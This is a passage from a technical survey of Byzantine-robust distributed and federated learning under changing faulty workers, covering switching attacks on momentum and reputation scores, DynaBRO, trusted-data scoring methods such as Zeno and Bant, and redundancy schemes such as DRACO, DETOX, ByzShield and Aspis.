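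With a shift of 0.3σ per round, a worker's total takes about 100 rounds to reach an alarm threshold of three standard deviations. Suppose a worker makes this shift for 50 rounds and then computes honestly. By then, its shifts total 15σ and its accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 7.1σ, so its total is 2.1 standard deviations out. After that, only the noise grows, so the total is 1.5 standard deviations out at round 100 and 0.75 at round 400. A server that doesn't detect the fault during the first 50 rounds will probably never detect it.

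Larger faults cause the opposite problem, because the server detects them immediately and removes the worker permanently. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1% chance per round of a detectable fault and computes honestly otherwise. The fraction remaining after t rounds would be 0.99ᵗ, which leaves about 366 workers after 100 rounds and about 7 after 500. At round 500, the noise in the average gradient would be about 12 times as large as with all 1,000 workers. Yet only about ten of the 1,000 are faulty in any round, so a server that discarded just the bad gradients would keep about 990 good ones each round.

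To keep half of its workers through 10,000 rounds, the server would need a fault rate below about 1 in 14,400 per worker per round. Exclusion works much better if a few machines cause all the faults. If 5% of the workers are responsible, the server loses only those 50 of its 1,000 workers.

Losing a removed worker's data matters most in federated learning, where phones or other devices train a shared model on data that never leaves them. In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) warn that fixed decisions can permanently exclude honest devices that have temporary network problems or unusual data.

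Excluding workers shrinks the pool, which can do more harm than their faults. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) simulated devices that report whether a radio band is in use, some of which alternated between honest and false reports. Ignoring devices with low trust scores helped greatly under heavy attacks, but at an attack rate of 40% it raised the rates of both false alarms and missed signals, because the result then depended on only the base station and the remaining trusted devices.

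### Amnesty at the end of each window

SafeguardSGD normally removes workers permanently, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues also describe a version that readmits every worker and restarts detection when the long window ends. A worker that has recovered from a temporary fault can then contribute its data again. This version can also tolerate faults that move to other workers at the moment of a reset, because the server no longer relies on outdated records.

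They tested resets under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, with 4 of 10 workers faulty. The version with two windows readmitted every worker every six passes over the data, or 3,000 rounds, and a version with one window did so every three passes. Both still trained well. Without resets, the server had caught all four faulty workers within 150 rounds. If it takes about as long after each reset, the faulty workers are active for only about 5% of the time with two windows and 10% with one.

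The guarantee still requires the same workers to stay faulty throughout each window. Dorfman and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect the set of faulty workers to change only when the server resets its records.

Suppose ten workers form five pairs and two pairs are faulty at a time. Every 25 rounds, one pair stops and another starts, so each worker is faulty for 50 rounds and honest for the next 75. A faulty worker shifts its gradients by 0.3σ. The attack adds at most 50 × 0.3σ = 15σ to the difference between any two workers' totals, while the threshold for a three-standard-deviation alarm over a 500-round window is 67σ. The long window doesn't help, because the attack adds the same amount to all ten totals every 125 rounds. The server keeps all ten workers, and their average is biased by 0.12σ in every round.

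Shorter windows would leave less room for switching, but they would make small shifts harder to detect. In a window of 50 rounds, a constant shift has to exceed 0.42σ to reach three standard deviations.

### Passing the fault between three workers

Worker momentum never excludes anyone, so it can't run out of workers. But a worker's running average stays biased by its faulty gradients after the worker recovers. Each honest round multiplies that bias by β, so with β = 0.99, about 72% of it remains after 33 such rounds.

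Dorfman and colleagues designed an attack around this delay. It uses three workers, only one of which is faulty at a time:

1. Each worker's turn lasts 1/(3(1 − β)) rounds, or about 33 rounds for β = 0.99. The fault then passes to the next worker.
2. In the first round of a turn, the faulty worker adds a large error to its gradient, just enough to bring the bias of its running average up to a chosen vector v.
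3. For the rest of the turn, it adds v to every gradient. The bias stays at v, because βv + (1 − β)v = v.
4. After its turn, the worker computes honest gradients and its bias shrinks. When its next turn begins 66 rounds later, the bias is still 0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 0.52 times v.

Dorfman and colleagues prove that, once every worker has had a turn, every average has a bias of at least 0.48v whenever β is at least 5/6. The table shows the biases for β = 0.99 as multiples of v. The last column gives the median of the three biases, which is roughly the bias that reaches the model if the server takes medians and the noise is small.

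| Moment | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of worker 1's turn | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| End of worker 2's turn | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| End of worker 3's turn | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Worker 1 faulty throughout | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the attack's weakest moments. Just after each handover, two workers have a bias close to v, and so does the median. The server can detect that the three workers disagree, but every message it could choose is biased.

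The error in the first round of each turn is about 49v, which a server could notice by comparing a worker's consecutive messages. The attacker doesn't need this large first error. If the faulty worker adds only v in every round of its turn, the three biases settle between 0.23v and 0.45v, and the attacker can compensate by choosing a larger v.

The attack needs 3(1 − β)T switches over T rounds. In the theory of worker momentum, 1 − β is proportional to 1/√T, so the number of switches grows only like √T, and longer runs need switches in a smaller share of rounds. If 1 − β is exactly 1/√T, the attack needs 300 switches in 10,000 rounds (3%) and 3,000 in a million (0.3%).

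With more workers, the attacker divides them into three groups, so a third of them must be faulty at once. The attack can also work with a smaller share. If 10% are faulty at a time, ten groups can take turns of 10 rounds each, and with β = 0.99 every average keeps at least 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40 of v.

Dorfman and colleagues tested the three-worker attack on a bowl-shaped loss with two parameters, over 3,000 rounds. They used β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995, which required 999, 90 and 45 switches respectively. In all three cases, the loss stopped falling before it reached the minimum, and a larger v left a larger error. When the same worker was faulty throughout, the final error showed no clear dependence on v. With the median and β = 0.99, the average bias would be about 0.85v. If both entries of v equal λ, that bias would leave the loss about 0.24λ² above the minimum, so doubling λ would quadruple the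 excess loss.

A two-parameter problem illustrates the proof but provides little evidence about real models, and its attacker knows β and times every handover. In a second experiment, with simpler switching, Dorfman and colleagues trained an image classifier on MNIST with 17 workers and chose a new random set of eight faulty ones every K rounds. The faulty workers reversed their gradients, and the server used the trimmed mean. Training failed with β = 0.99 at K = 100 but still worked well with β = 0.9 at K = 20. Both results fit momentum's approximate memory of 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9.

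The failure is easy to explain if the reversed gradients enter the workers' running averages. When the faulty set changes many times within the averages' memory, each worker's average contains about 9/17 honest gradients and 8/17 reversed ones. These mostly cancel, leaving only about 1/17 of the true gradient in every message, and no aggregation rule can recover the rest.

Momentum can work despite switching when faults are short and rare. In a test on CIFAR-10, each of 25 workers had a 1% chance per round of becoming faulty for ten rounds, so about 9% were faulty at any time. Momentum with β = 0.9 slightly outperformed the method that Dorfman and colleagues designed for switching. A permanent blacklist that caught every fault would have excluded most of the workers within 100 rounds.

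Newer guarantees for momentum often still depend on the faulty workers staying the same. Bolatov and colleagues, for example, divide the workers into one honest and one faulty group for the whole run.

### Buying back a good reputation

Reputation scores, a milder alternative to a blacklist, fall after suspicious behaviour and rise after good behaviour. A worker can therefore recover from a passing fault, but an attacker can also behave well until its score is high and then send faulty gradients.

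Researchers who study trust between computers call this the on-off attack. *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) studied attacks on trust scores. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes an on-off attack on video streaming, in which a malicious computer alternates between clean and corrupted pieces of video to keep its trust score above the threshold. The attack works because the system has to tolerate some corrupted pieces from honest computers with bad connections. The proposed remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises.

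FLARE uses this remedy. A worker's score rises by 0.05 after a good round, up to a maximum of 1, and falls by 0.15 after a bad one. Three good rounds offset one attack, so a worker that attacks in fewer than a quarter of rounds can keep a high score indefinitely.

Younesi and colleagues tested a worker that attacked 30% of the time, just above that break-even point, and behaved honestly otherwise. If the server judges every round correctly, such a worker loses 0.01 per round on average, while one that attacks 20% of the time gains 0.01. The test therefore didn't cover the attack rates at which the credits fail. FLARE combines these credits with other measures of behaviour, so this calculation doesn't predict how the whole system would respond.

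FLARE did well at the rate Younesi and colleagues tested. With 20% of workers malicious, it reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a separate test of detection, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attackers caught, was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on MNIST. They also found that disabling the slow recovery of reputation hurt accuracy more under this attack.

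A moving average of past behaviour gives less protection, because a score can rise as fast as it falls. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), 20% of the workers began reversing their gradients at round 10, and their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some scores recovered temporarily around rounds 40 to 50, when the attackers sent honest updates. According to the paper, the moving average, which gives the past a weight of 0.9, prevented a rapid recovery. But if each good round counts as 1, a worker with a score of 0.3 needs only about 15 good rounds to reach 0.85, the level that honest workers maintained.

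*A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) found the same difference in networks of connected devices. With an ordinary moving average, the attacker's trust score swung between high and low as it switched its attack on and off. An average that gave more weight to past misbehaviour kept the score low and let it rise very slowly, even during 200 time steps of continuous good behaviour. An honest device that had recovered from a fault would have regained trust just as slowly.

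Some systems also penalize honest workers. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), if the model gets worse after a round, the server lowers the reputation of everyone who took part. Honest workers who shared the round with an attacker therefore lose reputation and have to regain it in later rounds.

It is hard for a server to avoid forgiving suspicious workers, because honest ones sometimes look suspicious too. *DROP* (2025) adds up penalties over time so that the server can distinguish occasional false alarms from persistent attacks. It does this partly because faulty workers can outnumber honest ones in a single round by chance. For example, if 20 of 100 workers are faulty and each round uses ten workers chosen at random, at least half of the ten are faulty in about 2.5% of rounds. The probability of this happening at least once in 200 rounds is about 99%.

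Attackers who choose when to take part can do better than those who take part at random. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that a safe share of faulty workers overall doesn't guarantee a safe share in every round, especially if attackers wait for favourable rounds. Staying away from the other rounds also gives the server few chances to judge them.

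In two other papers from 2026, the attacker chooses which rounds to attack, but neither paper settles how well reputation scores withstand this. In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each malicious worker decides every round whether to attack or behave honestly to gain trust. The number of faulty gradients therefore varies, so a filter with a fixed threshold may remove honest gradients in one round and admit faulty ones in the next. The paper's own method relies on a few workers that the server already knows are honest.

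*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) argues that defences based on history fail against attackers that stay hidden most of the time. Its server uses its own test data to judge each worker by that worker's last five rounds. In the experiment with ten workers and 50 rounds, however, the server's judgments settled within ten rounds, and the attacker then kept its behaviour constant. Every method compared also kept about 99% accuracy on MNIST with up to 40% of workers compromised. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an attacker that keeps switching on and off.

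### How much history to keep

A method with a long memory can detect small shifts, while one with a short memory soon stops counting temporary faults against a worker and adapts when the faulty workers change. Dorfman and colleagues compare how much history the main methods use as the run gets longer. The table shows the results of their formulas for a run of a million rounds, leaving out constants. It also gives the smallest steady shift that would reach three standard deviations within each method's memory.

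| Method | Memory | Approximate rounds | Smallest visible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 1,000,000 | 0.003σ |
| SafeguardSGD, long window | T^(5/8) | 5,600 | 0.04σ |
| Worker momentum | √T | 1,000 | 0.07σ |

The last column applies only if the same workers stay faulty throughout the memory. If the faults move every 50 rounds, a shift below 0.42σ won't usually stand out. With 10% of workers faulty at a time, such shifts can bias the plain average by up to 0.04σ in every round.

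## Training methods that tolerate changing faulty workers

A server can reduce noise without relying on records from earlier rounds if each worker computes many gradients in the same round. Doing this in every round takes too much computation, since the theory for convex losses requires batches of about 10,000 samples in a run of 10,000 rounds. DynaBRO, which Dorfman and colleagues designed for cases where the faulty workers change, needs such large batches only occasionally.

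### One round of DynaBRO

Each round has these steps:

1. The server draws a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current parameters, each on a new sample.
3. For each worker, the server takes the first gradient alone, the average of the first half and the average of all 2ᴶ.
4. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the workers' values at each of these three batch sizes.
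5. It multiplies the difference between the full-batch and half-batch results by 2ᴶ and adds this correction to the single-gradient result.
6. If the full-batch and half-batch results are too far apart, or if 2ᴶ exceeds T, it drops the correction and uses the single-gradient result.

Suppose J = 3, the true gradient is 1.0, and worker 5 is faulty and sends values that are slightly too low.

| Batch | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 | Median |
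|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| First 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| All 8 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The server's gradient is 1.00 + 8 × (1.00 − 0.95) = 1.40. This is further from the true value than any of the three medians, because the method reduces the average error over many rounds, not the error in each round.

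To see why the bias falls, write R₁, R₂, R₄ and so on for the robust results at each batch size. Level J = 3 has probability 1/8, and its correction has a multiplier of 8, so on average it contributes exactly R₈ − R₄. The same holds at every level, and the average over all levels is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₄ − R₂) + (R₈ − R₄) + …

Everything cancels except the result for the largest batch. In a run of 10,000 rounds, that batch has 2¹³ = 8,192 samples, so the bias is about 90 times smaller than with single gradients.

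Workers compute few gradients on average because large batches are rare. Level J uses 2ᴶ gradients but has probability 1/2ᴶ, so each level adds one to the average number of gradients per round. With 13 levels, a worker computes about 13 gradients per round, or 130,000 over the run, compared with 100 million if it used batches of 10,000 every time.

This method makes the estimate noisier. At level J, the squared multiplier is 4ᴶ, the probability is 1/2ᴶ and the squared gap between the two results shrinks like 1/2ᴶ. Each level therefore adds about the same amount to the variance, and the total grows with log T. A smaller learning rate can compensate for this added variance, but not for bias.

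The cancellation requires R₄ to have the same expected value whether 4 is the full batch (J = 2) or the half batch (J = 3). Most faults from broken hardware or poisoned data would meet this condition because they don't depend on J. But an attacker who knows J can push the full-batch result up and the half-batch result down in every round, so that the errors add instead of cancelling. If the rule allows a bias of b with single gradients and b/√N with batches of N, the corrections can then add a bias of almost 6b. The check in step 6 wouldn't prevent this, because its limit has to allow for errors in both results. A server could avoid the problem by requesting the gradients in stages and deciding at random after each stage whether to continue. The attacker would then have to send the first four gradients without knowing whether J is 2 or a larger number. This would take two exchanges per round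 on average.

### Switching between rounds and within them

DynaBRO can converge even if a different set of workers is faulty in every round, because the impossibility result applies only when each worker sends one gradient per round. A DynaBRO worker sends up to thousands of gradients per round and stays either honest or faulty throughout it. The server estimates the gradient using only gradients from the current round, so a worker that was faulty in the previous round but is honest now contributes an average unaffected by its earlier faults.

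Switching within a round is more dangerous. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are faulty at any moment, but a different 10 are faulty for each of the eight gradients. By the end, 80 of the 100 averages contain a faulty gradient, so the median of those averages could take any value, and the server would multiply the error by eight. The single-gradient result is safe because only 10 of the 100 first gradients are faulty, so the server uses that result instead when the other two disagree too much.

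The limit for that check is proportional to V/√(2ᴶ), where V is the largest error an honest gradient can have, so the server has to know V. The limit in the proof is loose. With 100 workers, 10,000 rounds and a rule with a robustness coefficient of 0.29, it is about 8.5V at J = 3 and 0.27V at J = 13, so at low levels the check stops only extreme disagreements. If faulty workers change during a round, the check still keeps the expected error from growing with the batch size.

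Let S be the number of rounds in which the faulty set changes partway through. Dorfman and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient is at most on the order of

V√(γ/T) + V²γS/T,

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the loss. Here γ is twice the rule's robustness coefficient plus 1/n. The first term is what remains without switching inside rounds. The second is no larger as long as S is at most on the order of √(T/γ). Up to roughly √T such rounds therefore cost nothing in the long-run rate, which means 100 in a run of 10,000 and 1,000 in a run of a million. With more, the error grows in proportion to S, but it still shrinks to zero if S grows more slowly than T.

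The share of rounds that contain a switch depends on how many gradient computations the faulty set lasts. If the set changes on average once every 1,000 computations, about 0.9% of rounds contain a switch, or 90 in 10,000, which is just within the √T allowance. Very long rounds are too rare to account for most of these.

The theorem shows how the error scales but can't be used to predict its size. With the published constants, 100 switching rounds out of 10,000 in the same example already make the second term larger than 100V².

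A second version replaces the general robust rule with a median-filtered mean, which averages all the values within a set distance of a typical one. It also adjusts the learning rate automatically, so the operator doesn't need to know the share of faulty workers. When no workers switch inside rounds, its error depends on δ² + 1/n instead of δ + 1/n. For 100 workers with 10 faulty, that is 0.02 instead of 0.11. But it tolerates fewer switching rounds, on the order of √((δ² + 1/n)T). Whether automatic adjustment must always reduce tolerance for switching is an open question.

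### What the DynaBRO experiments tested

The MNIST test with reversed gradients also included DynaBRO. In that test, momentum with β = 0.99 failed even when the eight faulty workers changed only every 100 rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was about the same whether the faulty workers changed every 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds or never changed. Momentum with β = 0.9 still worked when they changed every 20 rounds, and slightly outperformed DynaBRO when they changed every 100. When the faulty workers changed too quickly for momentum's memory, models trained with momentum did little better than guessing.

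How well momentum worked depended on the attack. Under *A Little Is Enough* with a shift of 1.22 standard deviations, momentum with β = 0.9 and the geometric median did reasonably well even when the set of faulty workers changed every five rounds. Those faulty gradients still contain the honest average, so they shift each worker's running average but don't cancel the true gradient, whereas reversed gradients do.

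The second experiment used CIFAR-10, 25 workers and random faults. Faulty workers sent −0.1 times the honest average, and the server used the coordinate-wise median. The shares in the table are calculated on the assumption that a worker can't develop a new fault until its current one ends.

| Chance of becoming faulty per round | Length of fault | Approximate share faulty at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
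| 1% | 10 rounds | 9% | Momentum (β = 0.9) slightly better than DynaBRO |
| 1% | 50 rounds | 33% | DynaBRO much better than momentum |
| 5% | 10 rounds | 33% | DynaBRO much better than momentum |

Up to 18 of the 25 workers could be faulty at once. By the same calculation, faulty workers outnumbered honest ones in about 4% of rounds in the last two settings, which the theory doesn't allow. But the results were similar when Dorfman and colleagues capped the number of faulty workers at 12, so DynaBRO's advantage doesn't depend on those rounds.

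All methods computed the same total number of gradients. The researchers limited J to 7, so DynaBRO used about seven batches per update and made roughly a seventh as many updates as momentum. In most tests, its starting learning rate was also five times momentum's. The comparison favours DynaBRO in one respect, because the switching schedules are set in rounds. A faulty set that lasts five rounds covers about 35 of DynaBRO's batches but only five of momentum's. If the schedules were set in clock time instead, DynaBRO would have fewer rounds between switches and more switches within rounds.

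The experiments also left out the check in step 6, and every switch happened between rounds. They support the claim that switching between rounds does little harm, but they don't test the √T guarantee for switching within a round.

### When only some workers take part

DynaBRO doesn't help when so few workers take part in a round that most happen to be faulty, because computing more gradients per worker leaves the faulty ones in the majority.

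*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* limits the harm by clipping changes in the gradient:

1. In most rounds, a small random group of workers computes how much the gradient has changed since the last update, using the same data samples at the old and new parameters.
2. The server shortens any change that exceeds a limit proportional to the length of the last update.
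3. It combines the changes with a robust rule and adds the result to its previous gradient estimate.
4. Occasionally, a larger group computes gradients on all its data, and the server starts a new estimate from those.

The limit works because an honest gradient can't change much over a short step. If L = 1 and the last update had length 0.01, an honest change has a norm of at most 0.01, and the limit in the main theorem is 0.02. Even if every worker in the group is faulty, the combined change can add an error of only about 0.02. This maximum error shrinks as the updates get shorter, and a later round with the larger group replaces the estimate.

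The share of faulty workers in that larger group must stay within what the server's rule tolerates. If 25% of all workers are faulty and the rule tolerates 40%, the group must include at least 62.5% of all workers to guarantee this. The method also needs a fixed data set on each worker. Its proof assumes that the same workers stay faulty and that only the server's random choice of participants varies. Similar reasoning might cover workers that switch, at least if they share data, because the server keeps no separate record for each worker. The theorem doesn't include this case.

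The researchers tested the method with an attack called shift-back, in which faulty workers behave honestly until they form a majority in a round, then push the model back towards its starting point. With 15 honest and 5 faulty workers and 20% taking part each round, a simple classifier converged to the exact solution with clipping but made no lasting progress without it. For neural networks, the researchers applied the same clipping to worker momentum. No rule they tried withstood shift-back without clipping, but the momentum version has no convergence proof.

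*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* keeps faulty workers in the minority by storing the latest momentum from every worker. The server combines the new messages with the stored ones from absent workers, shrinking the stored ones a little each round. If 5 of 25 workers are faulty, only 5 of the 25 messages are theirs, no matter which workers take part. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 10% participation, ordinary methods using centred clipping collapsed during the first pass over the data, while this method usually reached the highest accuracy. It did poorly when combined with some other robust rules.

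The theorem covers a much smaller share of faulty workers than the tests, where 1 worker in 5 was faulty. In one example from the paper, with no averaging over past gradients, a rule whose robustness constant is 10, and 10% participation, the guarantee applies only if fewer than 1 worker in 540 is faulty.

Storing messages also makes the method more vulnerable to switching. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 and a worker takes part in 10% of rounds, its stored average covers about 100 rounds, compared with about 10 if it took part in every round. Even slow switching could then leave faulty gradients in most workers' averages.

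Both methods rely on the server to choose participants at random. If workers choose when to participate, attackers can take part more often than honest workers. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* gives a formula for the effect. For example, if 10 of 100 workers are faulty and take part in half of all rounds, while honest workers take part in a tenth, about 36% of the participants are faulty on average. The paper recommends waiting until enough workers are available and limiting the weight of workers that take part unusually often.

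### Scoring gradients on trusted data

A server with some trustworthy data can test what each gradient does to the model instead of comparing it with the other gradients. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, use this approach for faulty workers that may change every round. After the gradients arrive, the server draws a few trusted samples and gives each gradient a score:

score = loss now − loss after a step along this gradient − ρ · ‖gradient‖².

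The last term penalises large gradients, with ρ setting the strength of the penalty. The server discards the b lowest-scoring gradients and averages the rest.

Suppose the trusted loss is x²/2, the model is at x = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The honest gradient, 1, lowers the loss by 0.095, while a reversed gradient of −1 raises it by 0.105. The honest gradient scores higher even if 19 of 20 workers send −1. The method therefore needs only one honest worker, but b must be at least the number of faulty workers.

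Overestimating that number weakens the error guarantee. The published bound includes a permanent error proportional to (b − q + 1)(n − q)/(n − b)² times the variance of an honest gradient, where n is the number of workers, q is the number of faulty workers, and b is the number of gradients the server discards. With 20 workers, 8 of them faulty, this factor is 0.08 if the server discards 8 gradients and 0.94 if it discards 12.

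*Bant* points out an error in the proof of this bound. The server chooses the gradients that do best on its trusted samples, so those samples tend to make the new model look better than it is. But the proof treats them as an unbiased test of that model. The error also undermines Xie and colleagues' conclusion that one trusted sample per round would be enough in theory.

Bant, the method in the newer paper, turns scores like Zeno's into weights. Each weight combines the worker's current score with its earlier weight, so an honest worker doesn't lose all its influence after one unlucky sample. But a worker that turns faulty also keeps some of its old weight, so the server ignores any gradient that doesn't lower the trusted loss in the current round. The proof requires only one honest machine in each round, which can change from round to round, so most workers can be faulty.

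Bant's guarantee applies only to convex losses, but a variant called AutoBant has one that also covers non-convex losses. Each round, AutoBant searches for the combination of gradients that most reduces the trusted loss, without keeping earlier weights. Another variant, SimBant, gives more weight to workers whose updates lead to predictions similar to those from the server's own update.

The researchers tested these methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, using 100 recordings from a separate public collection as trusted data. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

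| Method | No attack | Wrong labels, 3 of 5 faulty | Random gradients, 3 of 5 faulty | Reversed average, 4 of 5 faulty | *A Little Is Enough*, 2 of 5 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Centred clipping, after mixing similar messages | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
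| SafeguardSGD | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Centred clipping and SafeguardSGD require an honest majority, so only the last column tests them fairly under attack. Zeno's low scores show that trusted data alone isn't enough. *Bant* attributes the low scores to Zeno's dependence on the assumed number of faulty workers. In its main experiments, the paper varies the attack and the number of faulty workers but doesn't report a test in which the faulty workers change.

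Testing every gradient also takes computation. With 100 workers and 500 trusted images, the server has to perform 50,000 image evaluations per round. A score based on ordinary images wouldn't expose gradients that plant a backdoor if they also lower the loss on those images.

### Workers with different data

DynaBRO's guarantee assumes that all workers sample from the same data. Dorfman and colleagues note that applying the method directly when workers have different data gives worse bounds than necessary. One difficulty is that larger batches reduce sampling noise but not the differences between workers' data. Faulty workers can exploit those differences to maintain a gap between the full-batch and half-batch results at every level, which the server then multiplies by 2ᴶ.

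The server can use trusted data to judge workers instead of comparing them with each other. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) introduces Grad-BANT, a successor to Bant. The server computes one gradient on its trusted data and gives more weight to workers whose gradients point in a similar direction, with a penalty for length, so it doesn't have to evaluate the trusted loss separately for each worker. To reduce communication, workers send random projections of their gradients, which have far fewer entries but approximately preserve lengths and angles.

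The guarantee covers non-convex losses and doesn't require most workers to be honest. Its error term for differences between workers shrinks with the learning rate, unlike the permanent term in Bant's bound, but the error of the trusted gradient remains. If that gradient can be 0.1 away from the honest average, the bound on the squared gradient can't fall below about 0.02. The result therefore depends on whether the trusted data represent all the honest workers, and 100 public heart recordings might not represent five different hospitals.

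However, Shestakov and colleagues assume a fixed honest set and define the training goal as the average loss over that set. If workers have different data, changing the honest set would change the goal. *Bant* avoids this by defining the goal over all workers' data and assuming that every honest worker's gradient stays close to the overall one. Its analysis covers workers with different data and a faulty set that changes every round, but its bound includes a permanent error of three times the largest squared difference that this assumption allows.

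## Checking the computation instead of judging the worker

Scoring gradients on trusted data can still give wrong results, because honest gradients differ from the trusted one. But a gradient is the result of a fixed calculation, so anyone with the same parameters and the same data sample can repeat the calculation to check it.

Honest workers normally disagree because they draw different samples. If two honest workers use the same sample, they should return identical vectors, so a shift of 0.001σ is as easy to detect as one of 100σ. The comparison needs no records from earlier rounds, so it works even if the faulty workers change every round. The δρ² limit and the impossibility result both assume that nobody repeats a worker's calculation. Repeating calculations avoids both but requires extra computation, and the main designs differ in how much they need.

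### Enough copies to outvote the faulty workers

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that repeats every calculation on enough workers to correct any error. If up to s workers are faulty, the server divides the workers into groups of 2s + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same data. At least s + 1 members of each group are honest and return the same vector, so the server takes the majority answer from each group and adds up the results. This gives exactly the gradient it would have computed without faults, and therefore the same final model.

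They proved that no scheme can guarantee this with fewer copies. In simple copying, for example, if 2s workers compute the same gradient and half return one vector and half another, the server can't tell which half is faulty. DRACO also has a version without separate groups, which needs the same number of copies. Each worker computes 2s + 1 gradients and sends one weighted combination of them, and the server locates the wrong messages much as an error-correcting code locates damaged bits.

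With 10 faulty workers among 100, the server needs 21 copies of each gradient, so the cluster does about as much useful work as 4.8 reliable workers. Enlarging the cluster barely helps if a tenth of its workers are still faulty, because n workers then do the useful work of n/(0.2n + 1) reliable ones, which is always less than 5.

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO with 45 workers, choosing 1, 3 or 5 at random to be faulty in each round, which is the fastest switching possible between rounds. When faulty workers sent −100 times their gradients, DRACO reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the geometric median never did. The table gives the seconds per round they measured for a large image classifier with five faulty workers sending a constant vector.

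| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 28 | 0.1 | 30 |
| DRACO, majority vote | 21 | 39 | 8 | 68 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 40 | 212 | 254 |

Computing the gradients took nearly 13 times as long with DRACO as with plain averaging, but each round took only a little over twice as long because communication took up most of the time. With a faster network, the extra computation would slow training much more.

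### Fewer copies, and some wrong votes

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses smaller groups, so faulty workers will win some votes. The server takes a majority vote in each group, averages the winners in batches, and applies a robust rule such as the geometric median to those averages. If 10% of workers are faulty and the server forms the groups at random, faulty workers hold a majority in about 3% of groups of three and under 1% of groups of five. The vote therefore leaves far fewer wrong gradients for the robust rule to handle.

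With q faulty workers, groups of about 3 + 2 log₂ q workers in theory leave only a few wrong votes. For q = 10, that means 11 copies instead of DRACO's 21. However, the guarantee holds only when a small share of the workers is faulty, below 1/40 according to Konstantinidis and colleagues. Rajput and colleagues also assume that the same workers stay faulty, but the votes use only the current round's messages, so the expected share of wrong votes would be the same in every round if faults moved between workers at random.

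An attacker who knows the groups can do much better than chance. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker who knows every assignment and can corrupt a different set of workers in each round. When the groups have three members, the attacker corrupts two workers in the same group, who outvote the third by sending the same wrong vector. With 15 workers in five groups, two faulty workers control 20% of the data, compared with 13% if no data were copied between workers.

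ByzShield assigns copies of the work so that any two workers share at most one piece of each batch. With 15 workers, the server splits each batch into 25 pieces and gives each piece to three workers. Faulty workers need two of the three copies to win a vote, so two of them can corrupt at most one piece per round, and three can corrupt at most three.

Aspis, a scheme from Konstantinidis and colleagues, creates one piece for every possible trio of workers, or 455 pieces for 15 workers. Each worker still does three times its normal share of the computation. Any two workers share 13 pieces, and the server checks whether their answers match on all 13. Honest workers always agree. If the faulty workers act independently and corrupt everything they compute, the largest set of workers in full agreement is the honest set, and the server identifies all the faulty ones in a single round.

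Faulty workers that cooperate can avoid this by contradicting only a few honest workers. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 of seven are faulty and contradict only workers 4, 5 and 6. Worker 7 then agrees with everyone, so the server finds two sets of four workers in full agreement and can't tell which one is honest. It falls back on majority votes followed by a median. But the attackers can then corrupt a piece only if all the workers assigned to it are among workers 1 to 6 and most of them are faulty. In general, q faulty workers can corrupt at most half of the trios that can be formed from 2q workers.

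The table gives the largest share of the batch that faulty workers can corrupt when there are 15 workers and each copying scheme uses three copies. These limits still hold if the faulty workers change every round.

| Faulty workers | No copies | DETOX | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
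| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

With six or more faulty workers, ByzShield is worse than no copying at all.

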